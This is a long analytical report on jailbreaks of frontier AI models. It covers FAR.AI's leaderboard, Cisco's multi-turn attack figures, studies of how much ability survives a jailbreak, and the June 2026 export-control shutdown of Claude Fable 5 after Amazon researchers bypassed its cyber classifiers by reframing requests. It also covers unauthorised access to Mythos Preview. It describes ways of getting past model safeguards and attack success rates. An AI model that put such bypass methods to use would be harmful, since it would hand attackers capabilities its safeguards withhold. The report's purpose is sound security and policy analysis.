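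FAR.AI therefore treats its test as a minimum requirement, and its announcement calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". A model that passes may still fall to a more determined attacker. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, published with the results, asks developers to use reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards so that known or easily discovered versions of these attacks don't reliably work. Other companies already use the necessary defences, so a model that fails could have been better protected.

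Research by Cisco suggests that fixed tests can miss many successful jailbreaks. *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Cisco tested 15 closed models, first with single prompts and then with conversations in which the attacker could keep trying after a refusal. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a low single-digit percentage of the single prompts succeeded, compared with nearly 25% of the longer attacks. The success rate rose from about 18% to 73% for Gemini 3 Pro, and from low single digits to between 11% and 16% for Anthropic's Claude models. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did comparatively badly on single prompts but had the lowest rate in the longer attacks, about 8%, so a ranking based on one kind of test may not hold for the other.

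Cisco counted individual successes rather than universal jailbreaks, and it tested earlier models, so its percentages aren't comparable with FAR.AI's counts. Even so, both found Anthropic's and OpenAI's models harder to break than Google's and the Grok models. In Cisco's tests, 88% of the longer attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast succeeded in its default setting, and about half as many succeeded when it reasoned before answering. FAR.AI tested Grok 4.5 only at its highest reasoning level, which usually makes a model harder to jailbreak. At a lower setting, Grok 4.5 might be even easier to jailbreak than the $58 figure suggests.

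FAR.AI's ranking describes the models of July 2026, and later ones may differ. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports tests of newer models by the security company Gray Swan. Google's Gemini 4 models were the best of those tested at resisting instructions hidden in the material they were reading. FAR.AI measured a different weakness, so this result doesn't show that Google has caught up on jailbreaks. Gray Swan also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure, which a fixed set of attacks would not reveal.

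### What an attacker gains by switching models

FAR.AI argues that someone refused by one model will probably try another, so security depends heavily on the available models with the weakest safeguards. The cost of misuse is the price of the cheapest jailbreak among the models that can do the task. If Grok 4.5 can do it, that price is about $58, no matter how much Anthropic and OpenAI spend on their own safeguards.

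The argument holds only for tasks the weaker-guarded model can do. FAR.AI checked that answers were specific and relevant, but not that they were correct or would help someone cause harm, so its count of 448 jailbreaks shows how readily Grok 4.5 answers, not how useful the answers are. Almost any model can do a routine task such as writing a simple phishing page, including open-weight models, which need no jailbreak once someone has removed their refusals. But an attacker who wants to find unknown flaws in well-defended software may need one of the few most capable models. If those are also the best guarded, switching to a model that is easier to jailbreak means losing the ability the attacker needs.

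The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, makes the same distinction in its draft system for rating jailbreaks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* explains that a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain if existing models or tools already offer the same help. A company's weak safeguards can therefore lower the rating of jailbreaks on its competitors' models. The same jailbreak of Sol would score lower if a poorly guarded model could also do the work, even though the public would be in more danger.

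The most capable models by definition have few substitutes, so their developers would be wrong to neglect safeguards on the grounds that a refused attacker will go elsewhere. Even where substitutes exist, an attacker who switches may have to open new accounts, learn how another model behaves and risk attracting attention at each company. FAR.AI itself describes a race between finding a vulnerable model and either giving up or getting caught.

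Switching can also lead separate groups to the same model. If safeguards on the best-guarded models block a criminal gang and a foreign intelligence service, both may move to the same less-guarded model, each with its own jailbreak. That model's developer could then detect and act against both if it monitored for misuse. However, a developer with weak safeguards may also have weak monitoring.

A jailbreak that worked on every major model would make switching unnecessary. In July 2026 a jailbreaker known online as "Pliny the Liberator" claimed to have one, but the claim is unverified. Testing it would require running the same unchanged method on each company's current model, using a preset list of harmful requests, and checking the answers. FAR.AI's experiments from the same month don't settle the question, because they show only that none of 1,500 particular attacks was universal on all four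 models. It is also unclear how long such a method would have kept working. By September, OpenAI reported that jailbreaks known from its earlier models no longer met its criteria on Astra, though that result isn't specific to Pliny's method.

Attacks sometimes carry over from one model to another. *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes a month-long competition in which people tried to make AI agents break their rules. Depending on the model, 15% to 50% of attacks also worked on a different one. FAR.AI's leaderboard tests found some attack components that raised success rates on both Grok and Gemini across the domains, and others that helped only in some cases. These results make shared weaknesses plausible, but they don't show that one method works on all major models.

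### How much ability survives a jailbreak

A jailbreak can also make a model less competent. If its answers are wrong, the attacker gains nothing by bypassing the safeguards and might have done better with a weaker model that didn't refuse.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss. It is hard to grade instructions for a weapon, so they used harmless questions with known answers, in mathematics and biology, and made models refuse them. They then jailbroke the models and compared their accuracy with that of the same models without the added refusals. If *A*<sub>0</sub> is the original accuracy and *A*<sub>*j*</sub> the accuracy on the questions a jailbroken model answers, then

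jailbreak tax = (*A*<sub>0</sub> − *A*<sub>*j*</sub>) / *A*<sub>0</sub>.

A jailbreak tax of zero means the model keeps all its ability. The tax is calculated only from the questions the model answers, so it measures the quality of the answers separately from how often the jailbreak gets the model to answer.

Researchers tested eight attacks on three sizes of Meta's LLaMA 3.1 and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The most damaging attack reduced accuracy on school mathematics by up to 92%. The middle-sized LLaMA normally solved 94% of these problems, so such a loss would leave it solving fewer than one in ten. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, accuracy fell by up to 26%, even though some attacks got the model to answer more than 99% of the time. Other attacks barely reduced accuracy, and an attack's success rate did not predict how much accuracy fell. The larger LLaMA models fared no better than the smaller ones.

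A year later, Anthropic researchers reported the more worrying result that a jailbroken model can keep most of its accuracy. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, from the small Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced testers who had attacked Anthropic's real safeguards. The researchers used five sets of multiple-choice science questions, asked each question in ten ways and kept the best result for each jailbreak, as a persistent attacker would. Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6, allowed to reason for as long as possible, lost 7.7%.

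| Test | Haiku 4.5, normal | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning, normal | Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning, jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 64.6% | 39.1% | 92.4% | 87.3% |
| Biosecurity knowledge (WMDP Bio) | 82.2% | 55.1% | 89.9% | 87.8% |
| Virology problems (VCT Text) | 47.9% | 32.7% | 71.9% | 67.4% |
| Laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 53.7% | 37.5% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
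| DNA cloning problems (CloningScenarios) | 57.6% | 39.7% | 97.0% | 73.2% |

Most of the loss for Opus 4.6 came from the cloning problems, where it lost about a quarter of its accuracy. Its average loss on the other four tests was 3.5%. Cloning problems need several steps of reasoning, and Zhu and colleagues found that losses were generally larger on tests that required more reasoning. They consider this finding only suggestive because it is based on five tests.

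These figures are averages over all 28 jailbreaks, but an attacker would choose the best one. AISI's automated technique for generating jailbreaks reduced the accuracy of Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning by 2%. It also got 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology requests past Anthropic's classifiers on the three models they protect. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were so few requests. Making the attack better at evading the classifiers did not make the answers worse.

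### Why the two studies disagree

The newer models are part of the explanation. A complicated jailbreak gives the model extra work before it can reach the question, and Haiku 4.5 often failed at this stage where Opus 4.5 succeeded. In the 2026 study, jailbreaks that added more text tended to reduce ability more, and the most capable models handled the extra text best.

Capability alone doesn't explain the difference, because Nikolić and colleagues saw no improvement from LLaMA's smallest version to its largest, which has about 50 times as many parameters. The attacks also differed. The largest losses in 2025 came from attacks in which another AI system rewrote the prompt, and Zhu and colleagues didn't include any of these. They also kept the best of ten ways of asking, which reduced the measured loss. In both studies, some jailbreaks caused almost no loss. That result is more important for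 security, because an attacker can discard the other jailbreaks.

The newer study covers only Claude models, and most of its 28 jailbreaks no longer defeat Anthropic's current classifiers. Timm and colleagues sensibly cite it as a reason not to rely on jailbreaks making models less useful. But neither study tested Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two models FAR.AI broke, and the quality of those models' jailbroken answers remains unmeasured. FAR.AI's attacks combined several components, which could burden the models in a way that reduces their ability.

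### Longer tasks

Multiple-choice questions are also a poor substitute for long operations that require many actions. In a preliminary test, Zhu and colleagues tried nine jailbreaks on 30 open-ended biology tasks, using a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training. The average loss of ability was 40%, with a range from under 2% to about 76%. The researchers had adapted the jailbreaks from ones designed for single questions, and they expect that a more skilled attacker could preserve more ability.

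A small loss of accuracy can grow over many steps. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a ten-step task 60% of the time. If a jailbreak reduces its accuracy at each step by 7.7%, it completes the task only 27% of the time. This assumes that the model can't notice and correct its mistakes. In cybersecurity it often can, because it can run code and see whether it works, while a mistake in a biology experiment may take days to show up.

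That may be one reason why OpenAI measured so little loss of cybersecurity ability. With blocking switched off, its best jailbreak lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's CyberGym score by less than 1%, on tasks that can involve hundreds of actions. OpenAI gives no figures for AISI's jailbreaks, but reports that they too appeared to preserve Sol's abilities on public tests of offensive cybersecurity. Another reason is that OpenAI reported the best result of an enormous search, while Zhu and colleagues averaged nine jailbreaks that nobody had tuned for the task. A capable attacker would look for a jailbreak like OpenAI's, so the 40% average offers little reassurance.

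In Zhu and colleagues' tests, a jailbroken Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning still scored higher on all five sets of questions than the older Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. An attacker who could get past Opus 4.6's safeguards would therefore have had good reason to do so rather than switch to Sonnet 4.5, even if Sonnet 4.5 had refused none of the questions.

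## Claude Fable 5: withdrawn three days after release

In June 2026, the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 over a reported jailbreak, three days after Anthropic released it. Amazon's researchers had got the model to do something its safeguards were supposed to prevent. The dispute was about how much, if at all, this would help an attacker.

### The release and the first jailbreak claim

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9. It gave Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Anthropic says that in the month before the launch it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards. Its June 12 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* adds that the US government, AISI, private organisations and the company's own teams had spent thousands of hours in total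 attacking the safeguards.

None of these testers had found a universal jailbreak, although Anthropic acknowledged at launch that AISI had made progress towards one in a brief initial test. The company thought someone would probably find one eventually. It also began keeping customers' data for 30 days to investigate new jailbreaks, a policy it says puts it at a real disadvantage with customers.

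Shortly after the release, Pliny the Liberator announced that Fable 5 was "liberated". According to SecurityWeek, the evidence was screenshots covering subjects including cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives, plus what Pliny presented as the model's system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a model). Anthropic replied that the post didn't demonstrate a jailbreak of Fable 5's safety systems, because a true jailbreak would have to get past the core safeguards and provide meaningful help. A month later, Pliny claimed to have a jailbreak for every major model.

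The system prompt proves little, since Anthropic publishes such prompts itself. The screenshots are harder to judge because when Fable 5's classifiers block a request, the system passes it to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, so an answer on a sensitive subject may not have come from Fable 5. In *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote that the restriction on creating cyberattacks had failed within days. Whether he is right depends on what counts as failure, and a few screenshots can't show that the model would help with a real attack.

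### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

Amazon's finding had much larger consequences than Pliny's post. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the vulnerability on a call with White House officials that had been scheduled for another subject. A commentator's newsletter, aicentral, in *Investor and Informant*, says Jassy acted more deliberately, personally calling Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others to pass on the findings. It adds that at least five other companies contacted officials that Thursday and Friday.

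Officials then spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, according to *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026). *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) reports that the officials checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency and felt they had "proof". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more time and information but didn't commit to withdrawing the model.

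Accounts of those calls conflict. In *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), White House adviser David Sacks says that the administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and had not previously heard about a national security threat. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), one source says that Anthropic initially dismissed Amazon's report as "not a real issue", while another says that the company never refused to resolve the matter.

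Most of these sources are anonymous and close to one side. The two versions may also differ less than they seem to. Officials who think they already have the evidence could see a company as obstructive if it asks for evidence instead of withdrawing a product within 90 minutes.

Anthropic received an export-control directive at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. The letter required a licence before Anthropic could provide either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere (quoted in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wrote the letter, was worried about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, according to a Reuters report cited in Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (2026). Anthropic couldn't separate foreign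 users from Americans, so it switched both models off for everyone that night.

Access therefore ended about a day after Jassy's call. Nobody has published how many hours Amazon's researchers spent on the jailbreak, but if they started when the model was publicly released, they had at most two days before the call.

### What Amazon's researchers obtained

The best outside description of the finding is by Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security and sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department. Anthropic showed her Amazon's paper and asked for her opinion. She says in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she appears to be the only outside expert who has read the paper.

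By her account, the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a direct request to look for security problems, but it worked on the flaws when given a different request, of a kind that programmers make every day. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs.

An attacker could use the same process to locate flaws, because a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it. But the sample was easy, since the known flaws were already public and somebody had known how to plant the others. Amazon's experiment therefore didn't show that the method could uncover obscure flaws, the ability that made the underlying model worth restricting.

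On June 12, Anthropic described a demonstration that found a small number of minor, previously known flaws. On June 30, it added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. This matters because a working exploit is closer to an attack than a list of flaws is. Moussouris mentions only test scripts, but these may be the same code, since one way to test a fix is to check whether an exploit still works.

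Anthropic then checked whether other models could do the same. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could all identify the same flaws as Fable 5. Anthropic also lists eight models that it tested on the exploit, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and says that every one could produce the same demonstration. It concluded that the method exposed no ability unique to Mythos-level models.

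This comparison is strong evidence about the outputs in Amazon's report, because an attacker gains nothing new by getting an exploit from Fable 5 if Haiku 4.5 can also write it. It is weaker evidence about whether the method also unlocked Fable 5's rarer abilities. Testing that would require applying the method to code with flaws that only a Mythos-level model can find, and Anthropic describes no such test. Anthropic also made the comparison itself and had a strong interest in this result.

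Administration officials gave a different account in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, which reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. That would have been a large capability gain, but it doesn't match what Moussouris read in the paper. The other companies may have found something else. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* reports only that other technology executives joined Jassy in raising concerns, which they could have done without a jailbreak of their own.

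### How the safety margin works

Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 depends on which requests its classifiers block. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, theft of data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits, penetration testing, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good actors |
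| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Debugging, managing software updates, analysing logs | Allow, though the classifiers block some by mistake |

The line between the two middle categories depends partly on what other models can do. When a new competing model can find a certain kind of flaw, a request for Fable 5 to find that kind of flaw moves from high-risk to low-risk.

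A perfect classifier could block the first two categories and allow the rest. Real classifiers misjudge requests near the boundary, so some harmful ones would get through. Anthropic therefore adds a safety margin by also blocking nearby requests that it considers probably harmless, so that only requests that look clearly safe are allowed.

Suppose 10,000 requests include ten harmful ones. With its boundary at the edge of the high-risk category, the classifier might catch eight of the ten and block 50 harmless requests. With a wide margin, it might catch all ten but block 500 harmless requests. Anthropic chose a wider margin for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing this would frustrate users.

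The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. A jailbreak makes the classifier pass a request that it should have blocked, and its severity depends on how far past the boundary the request lies. A minor jailbreak gets through requests that fall in the margin, or sometimes ambiguous ones beyond it. Narrow harmful jailbreaks and universal ones reach behaviour that Anthropic actually wants to prevent.

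Anthropic places Amazon's method in the minor group because finding flaws that other models also find is low-risk dual use. That seems right for most of the report. The exploit is a harder case, because Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk dual use and says it blocks automatic exploit generation. Its explanation is that every model it tested could write this exploit. That is a good argument that the exploit was harmless, but a weaker one that the classifier worked as intended.

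### The case for acting first

The government's case doesn't require the Amazon method to have been dangerous, only that it might have been. Let *p* be the probability that the method unlocks abilities that attackers can't get elsewhere, *H* the damage they could do with those abilities while experts investigate, and *C* the cost of withdrawing the model in the meantime. Withdrawing first makes sense if

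*pH* > *C*.

With invented figures of $10 billion for *H* and $50 million for *C*, a probability of just over 0.5% would be enough. Officials had some grounds for a large *H*, because Anthropic itself had kept Mythos-level models from the public as too dangerous. Sacks made this point in a post relayed by Coinlive, arguing that bypassing Fable's protections could expose the advanced cyberattack abilities of Mythos, which Anthropic had described as a kind of weapon, and that the company was therefore responsible for fixing the weakness.

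The method was also simple, so other people could have found it independently or learned it from someone at Amazon. Nolan cites a Semafor report, based on unnamed sources, that the government suspected a China-linked group had already used it. If that were true, the shutdown would have come after the method reached a foreign actor. But Semafor said it was unclear what evidence supported the suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access in their conversations. The report is unconfirmed and doesn't establish that two hostile parties were using Fable 5 in the same way.

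An official gave another reason in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying the model had to stay locked down until the government's national security systems were better defended, which could happen within weeks. This argument for preserving the adaptation buffer applies to everything a Mythos-level model can do, so fixing one jailbreak wouldn't address it. The same official said another company claimed to have jailbroken "Mythos", although Amazon's report concerned the safeguards on Fable 5. "Mythos" may just be a loose name here for the shared underlying model.

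### The case against a recall

Anthropic's reply was mostly about *p* and what other models could do. In a June 12 statement, it said that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow potential jailbreak, and that other public models showed the same level of ability. It also argued that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so applying this standard generally would "essentially halt all new model deployments". On that last point, Nolan cites an official who told Axios that other models on the market fell short of the level Mythos had reached, which would make *H* smaller for them.

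The order led to lost sales and also took both models away from people who used them to find and repair flaws. It applied even to Mythos 5, whose users Anthropic had vetted. If defenders fall behind while the models are offline, some of the harm the government hoped to avoid happens anyway. Moussouris thought the order would hurt defence without hindering attackers, who could turn to foreign and open-weight models outside US export controls.

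About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that they came from companies including Nvidia, Google and Adobe. The letter said that Mythos-class models are good at finding flaws and turning them into attacks but "not uniquely good", and that GPT-5.5, other Claude models and Chinese models could review code similarly. The signatures show that many practitioners thought the order harmful, but they add little evidence about the jailbreak, since Moussouris says that her colleagues hadn't read Amazon's paper. Her own assessment of the paper is stronger evidence, though she saw it at Anthropic's invitation.

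Some critics also doubted the government's motives. Anthropic was already in court with the administration, which had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes. CyberScoop quotes Senator Warner asking whether "objective national security concerns or something else" lay behind the order. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. That dispute may help explain why the two sides were so bad at exchanging technical evidence when they needed to do so quickly, but it doesn't prove that the order was a pretext.

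### What the government says it assessed

A technical assessment that the government made before the order could settle much of this argument. At a congressional hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, declined to confirm or deny Jassy's warning. S&P Global (2026) quotes him saying the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model".

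When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler said assessment was the job of another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He also said the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to. His answers leave it unclear whether CAISI examined Amazon's method before Lutnick signed the letter.

Anthropic reports that CAISI later tested both the original and the new safeguards and agreed that they are "extraordinarily strong". This description comes only from Anthropic. If it is accurate, it is awkward for the government, because CAISI, which is part of the department that issued the order, would have praised safeguards that the order treated as inadequate. The two positions would still be consistent, because even the strongest safeguards on the market can be too weak for the most capable model available.

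The order's legal basis was also uncertain. Export law can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether using a hosted model counts as a release, since the user receives answers but never sees the weights or source code. The government might reply that foreign laboratories can use those answers for distillation. The essay responds that export rules already exempt the machine-readable form of ordinary software from this provision, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

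The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence users in particular countries but applied to foreign nationals from all countries. On June 18, Rep. Liccardo's office asked the department in its *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) whether it had followed the consultation and public notice requirements in the relevant statute. A private company sued on June 23. These legal doubts could slow the government in a future case, because a developer that expects to win in court might not switch its model off within hours.

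### The fix and what it cost

Lutnick lifted the restrictions in two stages. On June 26 he allowed selected American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. His letter, quoted in *Fable's Return and Fallout*, cited "significant progress" in the talks. On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, and on July 1 Fable 5 returned for users worldwide, 19 days after the shutdown. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved US organisations.

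Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says that the classifier blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The percentage covers only that technique, and a new variation could succeed more often.

When the classifier blocks a request, the request goes to Opus 4.8, a weaker model that Anthropic's tests had shown could find the same flaws. The fix therefore probably did little to stop anyone finding the flaws in Amazon's sample, though the rerouting makes sense if the purpose is to keep people away from Fable 5's rarer abilities.

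The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic admits this but gives no figure, so outsiders can't weigh the extra blocked requests against the benefit. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had already complained about the original safeguards. Moussouris had predicted in June that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that trying would only make the model worse for defenders. The 99% figure, if correct, is evidence against the first part of her prediction, while Anthropic's admission supports the second. In a later post, Moussouris complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" that stop defenders and waste computing power.

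It isn't clear how much the classifier influenced the government. Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that in his June 30 letter Lutnick cited Anthropic's commitments to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the models, and work with the government on how it releases current and future models. The department reserved the right to restore the controls if Anthropic broke the commitments or circumstances changed. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* also found it unclear which changes had persuaded officials. In his public statements, Lutnick mentioned agreement within the government and the risk of diversion, but not the stronger national defences that an official had earlier given as the condition for release.

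The shutdown may have had one benefit that neither side planned. Moussouris and the press described Amazon's method publicly while Fable 5 was offline, and the new classifier was in place by the time the model returned, so readers of those descriptions never had a chance to try the method on an unrepaired Fable 5. The shutdown deserves only limited credit for this, because there would have been much less reason to publish the method if the government hadn't acted.

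Anthropic said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 by June 30. FAR.AI's fixed set of 1,500 attacks also produced none in July. Both findings predate Fable 5.1, the model's successor, and neither rules out a jailbreak that someone has kept secret. Anthropic expected further discoveries and opened a programme for researchers to submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anthropic and its partners, including Amazon, also began drafting a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks.

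### Amazon as investor, distributor and competitor

Amazon had conflicting interests in the outcome. It is a major investor in Anthropic (more than $8 billion, according to aicentral), supplies much of Anthropic's computing power, and sells access to Claude through its cloud service. But it also sells competing models there, including its own Nova family, and the export controls affected none of them.

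As an investor and distributor, Amazon stood to lose from a shutdown. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) raises the question of why it would harm a company it partly owns. The people involved may not have expected the government to react so strongly, which would fit Fortune's account of a remark made on a call about something else. Amazon may also have acted because it runs systems for governments and large companies, and would suffer if attackers used Fable 5 against them. A wish to hurt a competitor is also possible, but the reporting contains no evidence of it, and Amazon's investment makes it an expensive strategy.

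It is also unclear who proposed the tests. Nolan cites a Politico source who said that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. Amazon said only that governments often ask its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details. Answering a government's question is different from volunteering a complaint about a competitor, so this matters for judging Amazon's conduct, though not for judging whether the jailbreak worked.

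Rivals can be good testers because they have skilled staff and a reason to look hard for flaws. Moussouris says Amazon's researchers tried their requests on Mythos and Opus as well as Fable 5, so they could see how the same underlying model behaved with fewer safeguards. Few outsiders can make that comparison, which helps a tester tell whether a refusal comes from the safeguards or from a lack of ability.

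Amazon's paper stayed private, officials relied on their own reading of it, and Anthropic responded with its own tests. All three had something at stake, and the weakness in this case was that almost nobody else could check the work. An independent laboratory with access to the paper and both models could have tried the method on harder flaws before the shutdown or during its first days. Officials would have learned much more from that than from the phone calls.

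The shutdown also helped companies that had nothing to do with the finding. The newsletter aicentral reports that within a day, the Chinese companies Zhipu and Moonshot had released new models under licences that let others use them freely, and Zhipu presented the ban as proof that foreign customers couldn't rely on American models. Zhipu's shares closed 33% higher the following Monday. The newsletter's figures deserve some caution, but the incentive is clear, because a company can gain customers when a government withdraws a competitor's model, even if the jailbreak behind the withdrawal gave attackers nothing new.

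## Leaked access and leaked weights: Claude Mythos Preview and LLaMA

Two months before the dispute over Fable 5, a small online group reportedly began using Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model that the company had reserved for selected organisations. The group did not need a jailbreak because it had found a way into the service. The 2023 leak of Meta's language model LLaMA was different because somebody published the model's weights. Meta could not withdraw the weights after that, whereas Anthropic could cut off intruders once it had identified them.

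### Who was allowed to use Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and says around 40 more organisations received access. Anthropic offered $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It wanted defenders to find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable tool.

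In Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser, and wrote working exploits. One exploit combined four browser flaws to break out of two layers of isolation, which would normally take experts months. Engineers with no security training asked for exploits in the evening and had working ones by morning. This last result matters most for a leak, because it suggests that an intruder wouldn't need to be an expert.

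These are Anthropic's own claims, but its partners' results partly support them. Mozilla said it had used the model to find and patch 271 flaws in Firefox, and IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* reports that Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical. Senator Mark Warner said in June that the head of the National Security Agency had told him the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. The testing was authorised, and the agency declined to comment. In Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026), an unnamed official makes a weaker claim, that the model found flaws in classified systems.

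By late May, Glasswing had grown to about 200 organisations in 15 countries, according to CyberScoop figures that IBTimes UK cites. Each new member increased the number of people who could leak access. David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, said in April that thousands of people at the partner companies probably already had access and that a leak "was bound to happen", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*. If each of *n* people independently has a probability *p* of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak is

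*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If *p* is one in a thousand, an invented figure, the chance of a leak is 18% with 200 people and 86% with 2,000. Good controls can make *p* much smaller, but a programme meant to protect a lot of software needs many users.

### How the group got in

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on April 21 that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day it was announced and had used it regularly since. Bloomberg's source, who asked for anonymity for fear of reprisal, provided screenshots and a live demonstration. The group met in a Discord channel for people who gather information about unreleased AI models.

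*Tymoteusz's Shortform*, a forum post, quotes Bloomberg's report that one member of the group already had permission to use some Anthropic models because of contract work evaluating them. The group then used the naming format of Anthropic's other models to guess where Mythos Preview was hosted. A data breach at Mercor, a start-up that helps AI developers with training, had exposed details of that format.

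The Next Web describes this as a gap between Anthropic's controls on its own systems and a contractor's controls. Guessing the address seems to have worked because the member's existing permission, meant for other models, also covered Mythos Preview. If so, a separate permission check for it would probably have stopped the group, even with the right address.

The security researcher Lukasz Olejnik, quoted in techyes' *Anthropic claude mythos breach humiliation*, called the failure "entirely imaginable" and said the security industry had dealt with such failures for 20 years. Anthropic had also had a warning when Fortune learned of the model before its announcement, because the company had left details of it in a publicly accessible database.

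### What Anthropic confirmed

Anthropic confirmed on April 22 that it was investigating, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. The other details come from Bloomberg's source and the material they supplied.

| Question | Anthropic's public statements | The anonymous source |
|---|---|---|
| Did outsiders reach the model? | It was investigating a report that they had, through a contractor's environment | Yes, on April 7 |
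| For how long? | No answer | Regularly for two weeks, with access continuing when Bloomberg published |
| What did they use it for? | No answer | Harmless tasks, such as building simple websites |
| Did they reach anything else? | It had detected nothing beyond the contractor's environment | Yes, other unreleased Anthropic models |

Both answers in the last row could be true, because a contractor that evaluates models may have several unreleased ones in its environment. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* attributes the claim about other models to a member of the group, and Anthropic hasn't publicly confirmed it.

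Anthropic appears not to have published the outcome of its investigation by late October 2026. It also hasn't said publicly when it closed the group's access. The "two weeks" in most accounts is the time from the announcement to Bloomberg's report, so the group may have kept its access for longer.

The live demonstration is good evidence that the group could use the model, but it doesn't show what the members had done with it before. Gizmodo's *Some unknown group is reportedly using Claude Mythos without permission* quotes the source as saying they were interested in "playing around with new models, not wreaking havoc with them". People who collect unreleased models as a hobby might well behave this way, but someone who had used the model to attack a company would be very unlikely to admit it to a journalist.

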